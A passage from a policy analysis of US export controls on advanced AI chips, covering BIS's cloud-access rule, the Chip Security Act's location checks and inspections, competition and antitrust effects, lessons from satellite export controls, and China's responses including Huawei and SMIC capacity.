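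The rule also applies when the customer is not Chinese. If a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 GPUs to train a model for a company in Shenzhen, the data centre is supplying computing power "for" that company, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that the rule covers it. To detect this, the data centre would have to know who its customer's customers are.

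BIS presses data centres to find out about their customers. If a data centre refuses to provide enough of this information, BIS presumes that its chip supplier knew about a prohibited use. Suppliers can therefore no longer protect themselves by not asking, and Nvidia has a legal as well as a commercial reason to demand customer records.

Data centres that already provide this much computing power to companies from restricted countries have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. Those that don't could "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. WilmerHale note that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift. A data centre might therefore apply even if it is unsure that the law requires it to, because losing access to new Nvidia chips would be worse than applying.

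WilmerHale's doubt about BIS's authority is strongest where a data centre only sells a service. BIS has a stronger claim to authority when chips change use, because its regulations already define a change of use as a transfer. The government itself seems to have been divided. BIS unusually stated in its announcement that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

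The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access that could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The House passed it by a large majority in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it has not become law.

### What the Chip Security Act would add

A licence covers what a supplier and buyer plan to do, while the Chip Security Act would require suppliers to keep checking after delivery. The bill's June 2026 text covers only data centre chips, so it would generally exclude powerful gaming cards, even though some developers use them for AI.

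The Senate's 2025 bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before export. The department could choose any method that was already feasible, including software, hardware and physical measures. In a second stage, it would study stronger mechanisms with the Defense Department for up to a year and could then require them within another two years. This order makes sense because verifying location by timing replies from existing chips could begin long before anyone redesigned a GPU.

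The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for American chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026. It objected to "blanket mandates" for untested on-chip mechanisms, and argued that rushing to require them could make foreign customers trust American chips less (SIA, 2026). The objection to on-chip mechanisms is weaker against the version in the defence package, which Eastland describes as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. A supplier could presumably monitor inventory with software that lists the chips in a data centre.

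That flexibility would make the law easier to comply with but also to cheat. CSET rejected inventory software as insecure because an operator could falsify the list. If the Commerce Department accepted such lists without signed replies or inspections, a supplier could comply fully even if its chips had been smuggled to Shanghai. The law's effectiveness therefore depends largely on the regulations the department writes.

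The bill also contains a duty to report diversion. Under the 2025 version, a licence holder that obtained credible information about any of the following would have to tell BIS promptly:

- a chip is somewhere other than the place stated in the licence application
- it has gone to a different user
- someone has tampered with it, for example to fake its location.

On its own, this duty would reward suppliers for not checking their customers, because a supplier that never checks never obtains credible information. With location checks, though, a supplier could hardly claim to know nothing if 300 chips that should be in Johor stopped responding and the operator would not explain why.

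It is less clear whether silence alone would be enough. At Megaspeed, Nvidia could not account for about 50,000 GPUs, but it did not know that they had gone to another place or user. The regulations could require suppliers to report any chip they can't locate within, say, 60 days.

The bill would not require a kill switch, so chips already in China would keep working after they were reported, and BIS would be left to pursue whoever sent them there.

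### Can a company prepare for an inspection?

If suppliers meet the new duty with periodic inspections, a dishonest owner might prepare for each visit, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did with dummy servers.

How well an owner can prepare for an inspection depends on what inspectors check. The owner can copy labels and borrow empty server cases, but a dummy can't sign a random challenge with the missing chip's key. Moving one set of genuine chips between two buildings doesn't help either, because inspectors would see the same identities twice. The owner would need to bring back the missing chips. For 2,000 GPUs, that would mean moving 250 eight-GPU servers, which weigh about 130 kg each and more than 30 tonnes in total, across a border and reinstalling them.

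Someone might still do that for an annual inspection on a known date, and use the chips in China for the other ten months. Random dates make this much riskier. If inspections happen at random, on average *r* times a year, the chance that none takes place while the chips are away for *T* years is

*P* = e<sup>−*rT*</sup>.

For chips that are away for ten months, *T* is 0.83. With one inspection a year on average, the smuggler has a 43% chance of escaping. With four, the chance falls to about 4%.

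The objection therefore holds for scheduled visits where inspectors read labels, but it is much weaker for visits at two days' notice where inspectors also test the chips. Those visits would cost more, and many shell companies would still close before the first one.

### A vote for Congress and rewards for informers

A president can relax export controls quickly, as Trump did with the H200. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act as introduced in the House, chipmakers would still apply to the Commerce Department for licences, but the department would notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain sales to China. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that Congress could block a licence by passing a joint resolution in that time. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026.

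Congress would find it hard to block a licence. The president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. A president whose administration wanted to approve the licence would probably veto the resolution. Congress has a similar power over foreign arms sales but has never stopped a sale with it. In 2019 it passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. The notice period would still be useful, because it would give members of Congress a month to ask questions about a sale before it happened.

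The bill's ban would have a more direct effect. According to Eastland, it aims to keep chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell out of China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. That would take the decision away from the Commerce Department, whatever the president preferred. The bill also has provisions against renting advanced chips to Chinese AI companies through data centres abroad, which could give BIS firmer authority for its November rule, depending on their final wording.

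The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, would encourage people to report smuggling to BIS, which often learns of it late or from journalists. The bill would set up a channel for confidential tips, protect employees who report violations from retaliation, and pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines the government collects. For a fine the size of Seagate's $300 million, the reward would be $30 million to $90 million.

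Offering informants a share of fines could work well against smuggling from inside a large company. A warehouse worker or accountant at a server maker may notice a false destination years before an investigator does, and the company can afford a fine. The offer would work less well against a front company with three employees and no money, because there would be no fine to share. Informants could also be wrong or malicious, so BIS would need staff to check their tips.

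### Where the defence bill stands

As of 4 December 2026, neither the Chip Security Act nor the AI OVERWATCH Act was law. Congressional leaders had agreed to include both in the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. They had not released the final text, but Eastland's sources expected it within days. Eastland does not list the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act among the three chip bills.

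The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House version had no comparable chip provisions, so the measures had to come from the Senate. By 11 November the Senate's version contained all three, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed.

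Both chambers still have to pass the final text, and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the whole bill is unlikely to fail, but the chip measures are less certain to survive. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House persuaded negotiators to drop the GAIN AI Act from that year's bill. The act would have given American customers first claim on AI chips. By mid-November the administration had advised lawmakers on this year's measures but had not endorsed them.

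Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress meets, will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supports the measures, so a delay would probably not end their chances of passing.

### A licence to operate a chip

In May 2025 Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, described a plan that would go further. Regulators would write rules to track chips and to stop a chip from starting up if its owner lacked authorisation under export controls. This would amount to a licence to operate the chip, as well as one to export it.

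One way to do this would be to build the designer's public key into each chip. The designer or a regulator would then send the owner a digital permit that named the chip, gave an expiry date and was signed with the matching secret key. The chip would check the signature each time it started and at regular intervals, and would stop working when the permit expired. An owner who could not show where the chip was would not get a new permit.

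| | Export licence | Licence to operate |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Whoever ships or transfers the chip | Whoever runs the chip |
| When it applies | Before the shipment or transfer | As long as the chip is in use |
| How the government enforces it | Fines, prosecution and refusing later licences | The chip stops working |
| What happens after diversion | The chip works until someone recovers it | It works until the permit expires |
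| Most serious failure | A false buyer or destination | A stolen signing key, or a mistaken shutdown |

A smuggled chip would stop working when its permit expired, even if investigators never found it. If permits lasted 30 days, a chip stolen at a random point in that period would run for another 15 days on average. Smugglers' customers would pay much less for such a chip, which could deter some thefts.

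If permits lasted 30 days, an outage at the office that issues them could shut down thousands of honest owners' chips. Permits lasting a year would make that much less likely but give smugglers months of use. An attacker could authorise any chip by stealing the signing key, or avoid needing a permit by finding a way to skip the check. The scheme would not cover chips already in use unless their designers could add the check through an update that owners could not refuse.

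A permit alone would not solve the problem of rented computing, because the chip can verify its permit but not whether the customer using it is a university in Singapore or a developer in Beijing. The operator would still have to identify the customer, and a regulator would have to make honest customer records a condition of the next permit.

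## What do these duties do to competition among chip firms?

The duties before Congress in December 2026 would change how chip companies compete. They would cost a small designer more per chip than a large one, and they would give suppliers data about their customers. Some buyers might look for chips without tracking. A company that checks its own sales for violations also usually earns more if it finds none. These duties are much lighter than a system in which a designer issues permits for its own chips, which could let it decide which of its customers' machines keep running.

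### Who can afford to comply

Much of the cost of a tracking duty doesn't depend on how many chips a company sells. Someone has to write and test the attestation software, run the landmark servers and answer BIS's questions. Suppose, for illustration, that this costs any designer $10 million a year:

| | Large designer | Small designer |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold per year | 5,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Average price | $30,000 | $15,000 |
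| Revenue | $150 billion | $300 million |
| Cost per chip | $2 | $500 |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.007% | 3.3% |
| Share of revenue if the duty costs only $1 million | 0.0007% | 0.3% |

If the small designer keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, it makes $1,500 on each chip. The $10 million duty would cost it a third of that profit, and the $1 million duty would cost it about 3%.

The lower cost estimate is probably more accurate for a designer whose chips can already sign messages. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the Chip Security Act, points to a working prototype that located an H100 by timing its replies. A few generalist software engineers built the prototype in several weeks, but they relied on security features that Nvidia had already put into the chip. A start-up whose chips lack those features would have to add them to its next design, which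 could take years.

An amended draft of the act, published by the House Rules Committee, reduces this problem. It requires chips to be "secured by" security mechanisms, where the earlier version said "outfitted with". A small designer could then presumably pay for site inspections until its next chip was ready.

The foundry due diligence rule already favours established companies. Nvidia and AMD are approved designers, while a newcomer may have to design its first product without knowing whether TSMC can ship it freely.

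Complicated export rules can lead small companies to give up foreign sales, as happened in the American space industry. From 1999 to 2014, US law treated commercial satellites and their parts as munitions under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). In the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) report *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), 336 of the 3,780 organisations surveyed said they had avoided exporting products that fell under ITAR. One small company told BIS that "the complexity of understanding ITAR regulations exceeds the potential value of the opportunities". Another company turned down a Canadian order for magnets because it couldn't tell whether the rules applied.

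In the same survey, 47% of very large organisations used the export control system, compared with 18% of very small ones. Cost explains only part of that difference, since small suppliers often leave the paperwork to their larger customers. But *AIA backs study that claims export controls have hurt the satellite business* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2008) reports that a CSIS survey of more than 200 companies found that export controls hurt smaller suppliers most, because they relied on exports to help pay for research. The Space Foundation, an American non-profit, called the cost of compliance a barrier to entry.

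A chip start-up that sold only at home would face the satellite suppliers' choice when its first foreign order arrived.

### What a supplier learns from its customers' chips

Fleet Intelligence streams readings to Nvidia's cloud, including how busy a customer's GPUs are. A neocloud with no spare capacity will soon need more chips, and a seller that knows this can hold out for a higher price. If the GPUs are used less while the neocloud's business is expanding, Nvidia could guess that the neocloud is moving work to AMD's chips or Google's TPUs.

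Nvidia also competes with some of its customers. Google and Amazon buy its GPUs while designing rival chips. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave, which competes with other neoclouds for tenants. Nvidia's new requirement applies only to neoclouds outside the United States, but a legal duty on all exported chips would also cover Google's data centres abroad.

None of this shows that Nvidia has used fleet data against a customer. The European Commission investigated a similar conflict at Amazon, which could see independent sellers' figures on its marketplace while selling competing goods itself. In 2022 Amazon promised to stop using the sellers' private data in its own retail business. Nvidia could make a similar promise and let an outside auditor check that its sales staff cannot open the fleet data.

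The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that a location check reveals much less than the data suppliers already collect, which is a fair answer to complaints about privacy. But for competition, it matters whether customers can refuse to share data. If the law requires them to accept a location check and the supplier offers it only as part of a larger monitoring package, they have to share the other data that the package collects too.

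### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia, AMD and others, calls the security features the act would require "complex, costly, and unproven" (quoted in Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). Trade groups also want the technology tested at global scale before Congress requires it, and point out that some data centres have no internet connection.

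The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the technology cannot be tested at global scale before anyone is allowed to deploy it. For data centres without a connection, the bill allows on-site audits or a certificate from a US-headquartered company that keeps the chips under secure control.

The certificate could affect competition among cloud companies, because Amazon could vouch for its own site in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor would need an audit. The competitor might reasonably see the rule as favouring American companies, whatever its effect on smuggling.

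SIA and its allies have criticised other bills more strongly. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) told congressional leaders that the GAIN AI Act would be "impossible to comply with as a practical matter". ITI (2025), a trade group for the wider technology industry, warned that the act would burden American chip companies while their Chinese competitors faced nothing similar. The act was about giving American buyers priority, so these complaints are little evidence of what it would cost to check a chip's location. But ITI's point about Chinese competitors applies to any duty that covers only one country's suppliers.

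SIA also worries about foreign customers' trust, which depends on who does the tracking. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a government mandate would look like deeper US control over American AI products. CSIS also warns that poorly designed rules could erode trust.

These are still predictions, but Nvidia's new requirement should soon test them. If foreign neoclouds start to replace Nvidia's chips in 2027 and give tracking as the reason, the objection will be much stronger. The neoclouds would have few alternatives, because the act would also cover AMD's and Google's exports, and US law already extends to most advanced chips that TSMC makes for foreign designers. A buyer trying to avoid American rules would probably need a chip made in China.

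### Did export controls ruin the satellite industry?

Opponents of the chip bills often cite what happened to American satellites. Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted in 1998 to reclassify satellites, wrote in Townhall in November 2026 that the law gave foreign competitors a reason to build without American parts. He urged Congress not to repeat the mistake with chips.

In 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. Two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, helped investigate this failure and an earlier one, and allegedly gave China information that could improve its missiles. Congress responded through the annual defence bill, the same route the chip measures are taking now. It moved commercial satellites to the munitions list, so manufacturers needed the State Department's approval even to discuss technical details with customers and insurers.

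The French company Alcatel then began to market an "ITAR-free" satellite, with no American parts that would bring it under US law. According to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* (2006), Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004.

Estimates of the American decline vary because they cover different satellites and periods. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) used a trade group's figures to report a fall from 75% to 45% in less than two years. The Space Review gives 83% before the change and 50% after. A 2007 Air Force and Commerce Department study found that the American share of manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005.

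Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, found that the American share later recovered, returning toward its old level by 2009 and reaching 69% in 2013, while satellites were still legally munitions. In 2011, executives had told Satellite Today that the industry might never regain its former position (*Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry*).

Timing also weakens the case against ITAR. Manufacturers record revenue when a satellite is launched, usually two or three years after the order. Any fall in revenue by the end of 2000 therefore came mostly from orders placed before the rules changed. The first "ITAR-free" satellite was not launched until April 2005, so such satellites can explain very little of the low American share in 2002–2005.

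Hoffner gives other causes. The dot-com bubble burst, a recession followed in 2001, and the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt. Europe and China were building up their own space industries anyway. Some foreign satellite operators were partly owned by governments that preferred local manufacturers. By 2013 Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had abandoned its "ITAR-free" satellites, and the State Department found that the most successful of them had always contained controlled American parts.

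ITAR still hurt American suppliers. The Space Review reported in 2006 that no Chinese operator had bought a satellite covered by US export rules since 1999. In 2003 Arabsat ordered two satellites from the European company Astrium instead of its usual American supplier, mainly because it feared delays over export approval. Canada's Telesat also chose Astrium, after tiring of the paperwork. In BIS's survey, 35% of the 995 organisations that exported under the controls said they had lost sales from 2009 to 2012, worth between $988 million and $2 billion in total. Unlike Arabsat and Telesat, which were buyers, exporters have an incentive to blame regulation for lost orders.

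The 69% figure may also overstate the industry's strength. If it includes satellites for the US government, which would rarely buy from a foreign manufacturer, it doesn't show whether customers who were free to buy elsewhere came back. The evidence supports the claim that the industry lost orders and small suppliers were seriously harmed, but not that the US permanently lost its lead.

The satellite rules resemble the chip licences of November 2026 more than they resemble the tracking duty. Arabsat feared that Washington would hold up its satellite, but a location check after delivery holds up nothing unless the chip fails it. Satellite buyers also had good European alternatives, while most alternatives to Nvidia's chips come from American designers or depend on TSMC.

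A better lesson is that laws are hard to change. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that the controls on ordinary commercial satellites put American manufacturers at a disadvantage with no noticeable benefit to security. But a 1998 law had taken away the president's power to relax them, and the relaxed controls did not take effect until November 2014. The AI OVERWATCH Act has a similar problem because it would write a ban on particular chips into law. The Chip Security Act leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department, which could drop a method that failed.

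### Would verified chips be easier to export?

Supporters argue that tracking would help American chip companies sell more. If BIS can't tell where chips go, it has to choose between blocking sales to Malaysia and accepting that some chips will reach China. If tracking let BIS check that the chips were still in Malaysia, it could approve the sales.

Six companies that specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology made this case to congressional leaders in June 2026. Perlo reported that they predicted "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions". One of them, GeoComply, sells location checks to businesses such as Amazon Prime Video and the betting company FanDuel. In February, it had promoted the act in a paper written with the American Security Fund, an advocacy group. These companies could win contracts if Congress passed the act, just as SIA's members could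 save money if it failed.

Other supporters have no such product to sell. Three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, asked House leaders in August 2026 to put the chip bills into the defence package, according to Semafor. The White House opposed the bills at the time.

The idea is more convincing when the government commits to the exchange in advance. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, published by rebuilding.tech and written by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, sets out one version. Under the rules of early 2025, a company in many countries could import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence. Burga proposed cutting this limit to 200 in countries with a high risk of diversion, but keeping it at 1,700 for chips with certified security features.

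At the same price per chip, the certificate would be worth up to $37.5 million a year in licence-free sales to each buyer, so chip designers would compete to offer better security. Newcomers would be at a disadvantage, though, because Burga would make designers prove that their security features work, and a small designer would have to spread the cost of testing over far fewer chips.

There appears to be no public record of BIS approving a sale because the chips could prove their location, and neither Burga nor the Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites one. BIS came closest in its 2025 rules for data centre companies that wanted standing permission to import chips. The companies had to be able to show that the chips had not left the approved country, and BIS named timing checks as one possible method. BIS has since dropped those rules.

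The November 2026 rule also does little to reward verification, because its main exemption in the five high-risk countries depends on whether the buyer has an American owner. A Malaysian neocloud that ran perfect location checks would still need a licence, while Amazon would not. BIS could test the supporters' claim by offering faster decisions to neoclouds that accept checks and then comparing diversion rates.

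### Paying to find nothing

The Chip Security Act would leave most of the checking to suppliers, which would hold the location data themselves. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable".

Whether ignorance pays depends on the likely fine. Suppose that a designer would make a $60 million profit on a $100 million order, and that a careful check would show that the buyer is a front company. Checking costs the designer its $60 million. If it doesn't check and later pays the maximum civil fine, twice the value of the sale, it loses $200 million. In purely financial terms, not checking pays unless the chance of that fine is above

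60 ÷ 200 = 30%.

Actual fines can be much lower. Seagate's $300 million penalty was about 27% of the value of its sales to Huawei. At that rate the designer in the example would pay $27 million and still come out ahead, even if BIS caught every case.

A real company would also worry about criminal charges, its reputation and losing its right to export. When chips are scarce, refusing a suspicious buyer costs a supplier very little, because another customer will buy the same GPUs. Scarcity may have made it easier for Nvidia to stop selling to Megaspeed. Refusals will cost more as the packaging shortage eases. Regulators should therefore be most careful about relying on suppliers when they have unsold chips.

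### Antitrust and the dominant supplier

US antitrust law allows a company to be large but forbids a dominant one from keeping its position by unfairly excluding competitors. Nvidia's Southeast Asian partners have to enrol in Fleet Intelligence, and if Nvidia used data from it to punish customers for buying AMD's chips, it could face a serious antitrust case. Nvidia could defend collecting location data as part of complying with export controls, but detailed utilisation data would be harder to justify that way.

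The rules could entrench Nvidia even if it did nothing wrong. If BIS accepted Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence as the standard way to comply, AMD would have to persuade officials that its own system was just as good, and a neocloud with both companies' chips might have to run two systems. BIS could avoid this by specifying what a chip must do, such as return a signed reply within a set time, and accepting any company's software that meets the requirement. Officials who depended on one company's data might also hesitate to support an antitrust case against it.

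Antitrust law also limits what competitors can do together. A buyer blocked by one supplier, as Megaspeed was by Nvidia, may still get chips elsewhere. But if Nvidia, AMD and the server makers agreed on a shared list of buyers not to supply, a buyer on it could accuse them of an illegal boycott. Sharing detailed sales records could also help them coordinate prices. The government can avoid the boycott problem by issuing the list itself, and the pricing problem by keeping the register closed to competitors.

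Breaking up Nvidia would not necessarily weaken oversight. If a court split it into two chip designers, the register would gain one more company, and TSMC would still make the dies for both. Suppose that each designer has a 5% chance of keeping poor records. With five designers, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 23%,

and with 20 designers it is 64%. Smugglers would look for the careless one. But if a designer with two thirds of the market keeps poor records, the damage is much greater than if a small one does. More competition makes some failure more likely and each failure smaller.

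Competition could also make suppliers less strict, because a buyer refused by one could go to another. Applying the same checks to all suppliers would remedy this, but someone other than the suppliers would again have to set the standard.

### Who should run the register?

| | Supplier | Government | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Nvidia, through Fleet Intelligence | BIS | A contractor or non-profit chosen by the government |
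| Main advantage | Already has the data and the contact with customers | Can demand records from every supplier and punish false ones | Doesn't sell chips, and can spread costs fairly |
| Main weakness | Loses sales when it finds diversion | Has too few staff, and foreign buyers may distrust it | Has no legal power of its own |
| Who sees commercial data | A competitor or a seller | Officials | The operator's staff |

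A register run by suppliers would be the quickest to set up, but each supplier would keep its own, and a chip sold through several companies could go missing from the records. BIS could combine the records if it had the staff.

An independent operator would help small designers most. If a shared service cost $11 million a year, CNAS's estimate for its own register and inspections, the two designers in the first example could split the bill by the number of chips they sold. Each would pay about $2.20 per chip, so the small designer would pay about $44,000 a year, compared with $10 million for a system of its own.

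American telephone companies already share a database in this way. Customers can keep their numbers when they change companies, so every company needs to know where to send each call. A 1996 law requires the Federal Communications Commission to appoint an impartial administrator for phone numbers and to share the costs fairly among carriers. The defence company Lockheed Martin ran the database for moving numbers between companies. It sold that business in 1999, when its plan to buy the satellite company Comsat threatened its neutrality.

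For chips, a sensible division would have BIS keep the register and punish violations, and an independent operator time the chips' replies. Suppliers would provide serial numbers and keys but would not see each other's records. The government should choose the operator and pay it from a fee on every chip, because an operator that suppliers could hire and dismiss would share their reasons for not looking hard. GeoComply or a competitor could bid, provided it had no stake in a chip company. Foreign governments might still object to an American operator, since a US court could order it to hand over their companies' data.

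## How do China and US allies respond?

Foreign governments have reason to be wary of an American company that holds records about them. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained data from SWIFT, the Belgian organisation that carries the messages banks use to arrange international payments. In 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

The political scientists Farrell and Newman argue in *Weaponised interdependence* (2019) that this kind of power comes from the shape of economic networks. Businesses looking for efficiency end up dealing through a few very well-connected firms, or hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can then use the hub's information to watch other countries, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, or cut them off from the hub, which they call the *chokepoint effect*.

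A government also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub. The United States and its allies could use SWIFT both to monitor banks and to exclude them. The United States could use the internet only for monitoring, because it had no institutions for making its internet companies shut other countries out.

The US can use sales reports to BIS and location data from Fleet Intelligence to monitor where AI chips go, and it can cut buyers off by refusing licences. The foreign direct product rule extends the licence requirement to chips made in Taiwan. Cutting off chip sales takes longer to have an effect than cutting a bank off from SWIFT, which disrupts its payments by the next day, because GPUs already in China keep working. Refusing licences only slows the growth of China's stock of chips. Restrictions on chipmaking machines can also disrupt machines already delivered, because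 they need a steady supply of parts, software and repairs.

Cutting off Chinese developers' access to chips also makes them harder to monitor. A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips from a licensed data centre leaves records that BIS can request. If it loses that access and switches to Huawei's chips, BIS can no longer monitor it.

Farrell and Newman predict that governments targeted through a network will try to leave it, rebuild it or find hubs of their own to use in return. Leaving would hurt them, so they stay until staying would hurt them more. For example, after the United States barred its companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, in 2018, Beijing appears to have begun to seriously reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. The theory gives no timescale for rebuilding, which matters a great deal for chips.

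### The H20 dispute and China's limits on buying

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip, according to Fortune (2025). The United States had lifted its block on H20 sales two weeks earlier. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed mature tracking and remote shutdown technology in Nvidia's chips, and cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, as TRT World (2025) reported. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) also mentioned that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips.

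Nvidia denied the accusation in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, where its security chief, David Reber Jr., wrote that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors."

The regulator published no technical evidence, and its claim is open to doubt. A reader replying to Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, pointed out that a GPU sits inside a server and doesn't handle the network connection. An operator that blocked outside connections would also block a remote shutdown command. The regulator may have been thinking of remarks like Bill Foster's two months earlier about the tracking technology already in Nvidia's chips.

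China's underlying worry looks more reasonable than it did then. Fleet Intelligence went from optional to compulsory for foreign neoclouds within a year, and a Chinese buyer can't be sure what Nvidia or Congress will require next. It is still neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, since operators install it knowingly and it can't switch a GPU off.

Beijing then started to discourage purchases. According to press reports, officials urged companies to avoid the H20 in August 2025, and the next month they told large internet companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed for China. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips.

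In January 2026, as Washington was easing its terms for H200 sales, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had told customs officers not to let the chips in. Later that month, they reportedly approved a first batch for a few big technology companies. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under licence, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region between August and October 2026, according to Eastland.

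China is short of AI chips but limits purchases of Nvidia's, probably because each company's interests differ from the state's. Any one Chinese developer is better off with Nvidia's chips and its CUDA software as long as everyone else uses them too. Farrell and Newman note that a challenger to an established hub has to persuade many users to move together. A purchase limit forces Chinese developers to do this, and it gives Huawei customers while its software is still worse than Nvidia's.

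China set up its third national chip fund in 2024, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The Financial Times reported in 2025 that some local governments were cutting electricity bills for data centres that used Chinese chips.

### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Chip counts overstate Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's, because each Huawei chip does less computation. Huawei's plans, published in September 2025, list a speed of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the Ascend 950, which is due in 2026. Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so a million Ascend 950s would match the combined speed of about 505,000 H100s.

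Epoch AI's estimates of shipments already adjust for this. Multiplying the world total by Huawei's rounded share gives:

| H100-equivalents shipped | Q1 2024 | Q3 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | about 45,000 | about 117,000 | 2.6 times |
| Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD | about 855,000 | about 3,783,000 | 4.4 times |

Huawei was growing quickly and still falling further behind.

Its plans for 2026 don't obviously change this. The Ascend 910C has about 80% of an H100's peak speed, so the reported target of 600,000 would come to

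600,000 × 0.8 = 480,000 H100-equivalents,

or 120,000 a quarter, about the same as in late 2025. Bloomberg reported a wider target of up to 1.6 million dies across all Ascend chips. At 0.4 H100-equivalents per die, that makes 160,000 a quarter. These are targets, and some of the dies may come from the stock that TSMC made before the Sophgo order came to light.

The chip foundry SMIC makes Huawei's newer dies. In late 2025 it reported a total capacity of more than a million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, but most of that is for older processes, and it doesn't disclose its 7nm output. Its 5% share of world foundry revenue is therefore a poor guide to how many AI chips it can make.

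SMIC showed that it could get around some of the export controls in August 2023, when Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone with a 7nm SMIC processor. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* describes the phone as Huawei's return to the 5G business after the controls had effectively cut it off. Huawei has replaced an American designer and a Taiwanese foundry, but it still depends on the Dutch toolmaker ASML. SMIC's 7nm lines use ASML machines, and China has no equivalent in volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

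These are immersion machines, which print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a layer of water. They can't print lines as fine as EUV machines can, so SMIC prints the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and raises the risk of defects. Tim Rühlig, an analyst at the European Union Institute for Security Studies, told DW, the German broadcaster, that China may need "a decade or so" to catch up.

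Chinese companies are doing much better with other tools. They supplied 23.2% of China's chipmaking equipment in 2025, up from 8% in 2021, according to Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*, which projects 39% for 2030. Progress depends on the tool:

| Type of tool | Chinese suppliers' share in China, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Adding thin films, etching and cleaning, polishing | Over 30% |
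| Implanting ions, handling light-sensitive coatings, measuring and inspecting | About 12% |
| Lithography | Much lower, and mostly for packaging |

Yole Group also finds that China still depends on imports for the most advanced measuring tools. In February 2026, TrendForce's *Three Chinese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly Enter Global Top 20* relayed a similar estimate of 20% to 30% from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Nikkei ranked Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, fifth in the world by sales.

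In September 2026 Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise of CSET updated their analysis with 2025 data. According to the summary on CSET's *Compete* page, they found that Chinese toolmakers were still steadily gaining market share, especially in ion implantation, deposition and etching.

### Did export controls cause this growth?

Critics often say that export controls created the Chinese industry they were meant to hold back. The controls could plausibly have done so by giving Chinese toolmakers more customers to learn from. Chinese fabs used to prefer proven foreign tools, but once the controls took those away, the fabs had to buy Chinese tools and help improve them. CSET concluded in 2025 that the controls had "almost certainly" added to demand for Chinese equipment.

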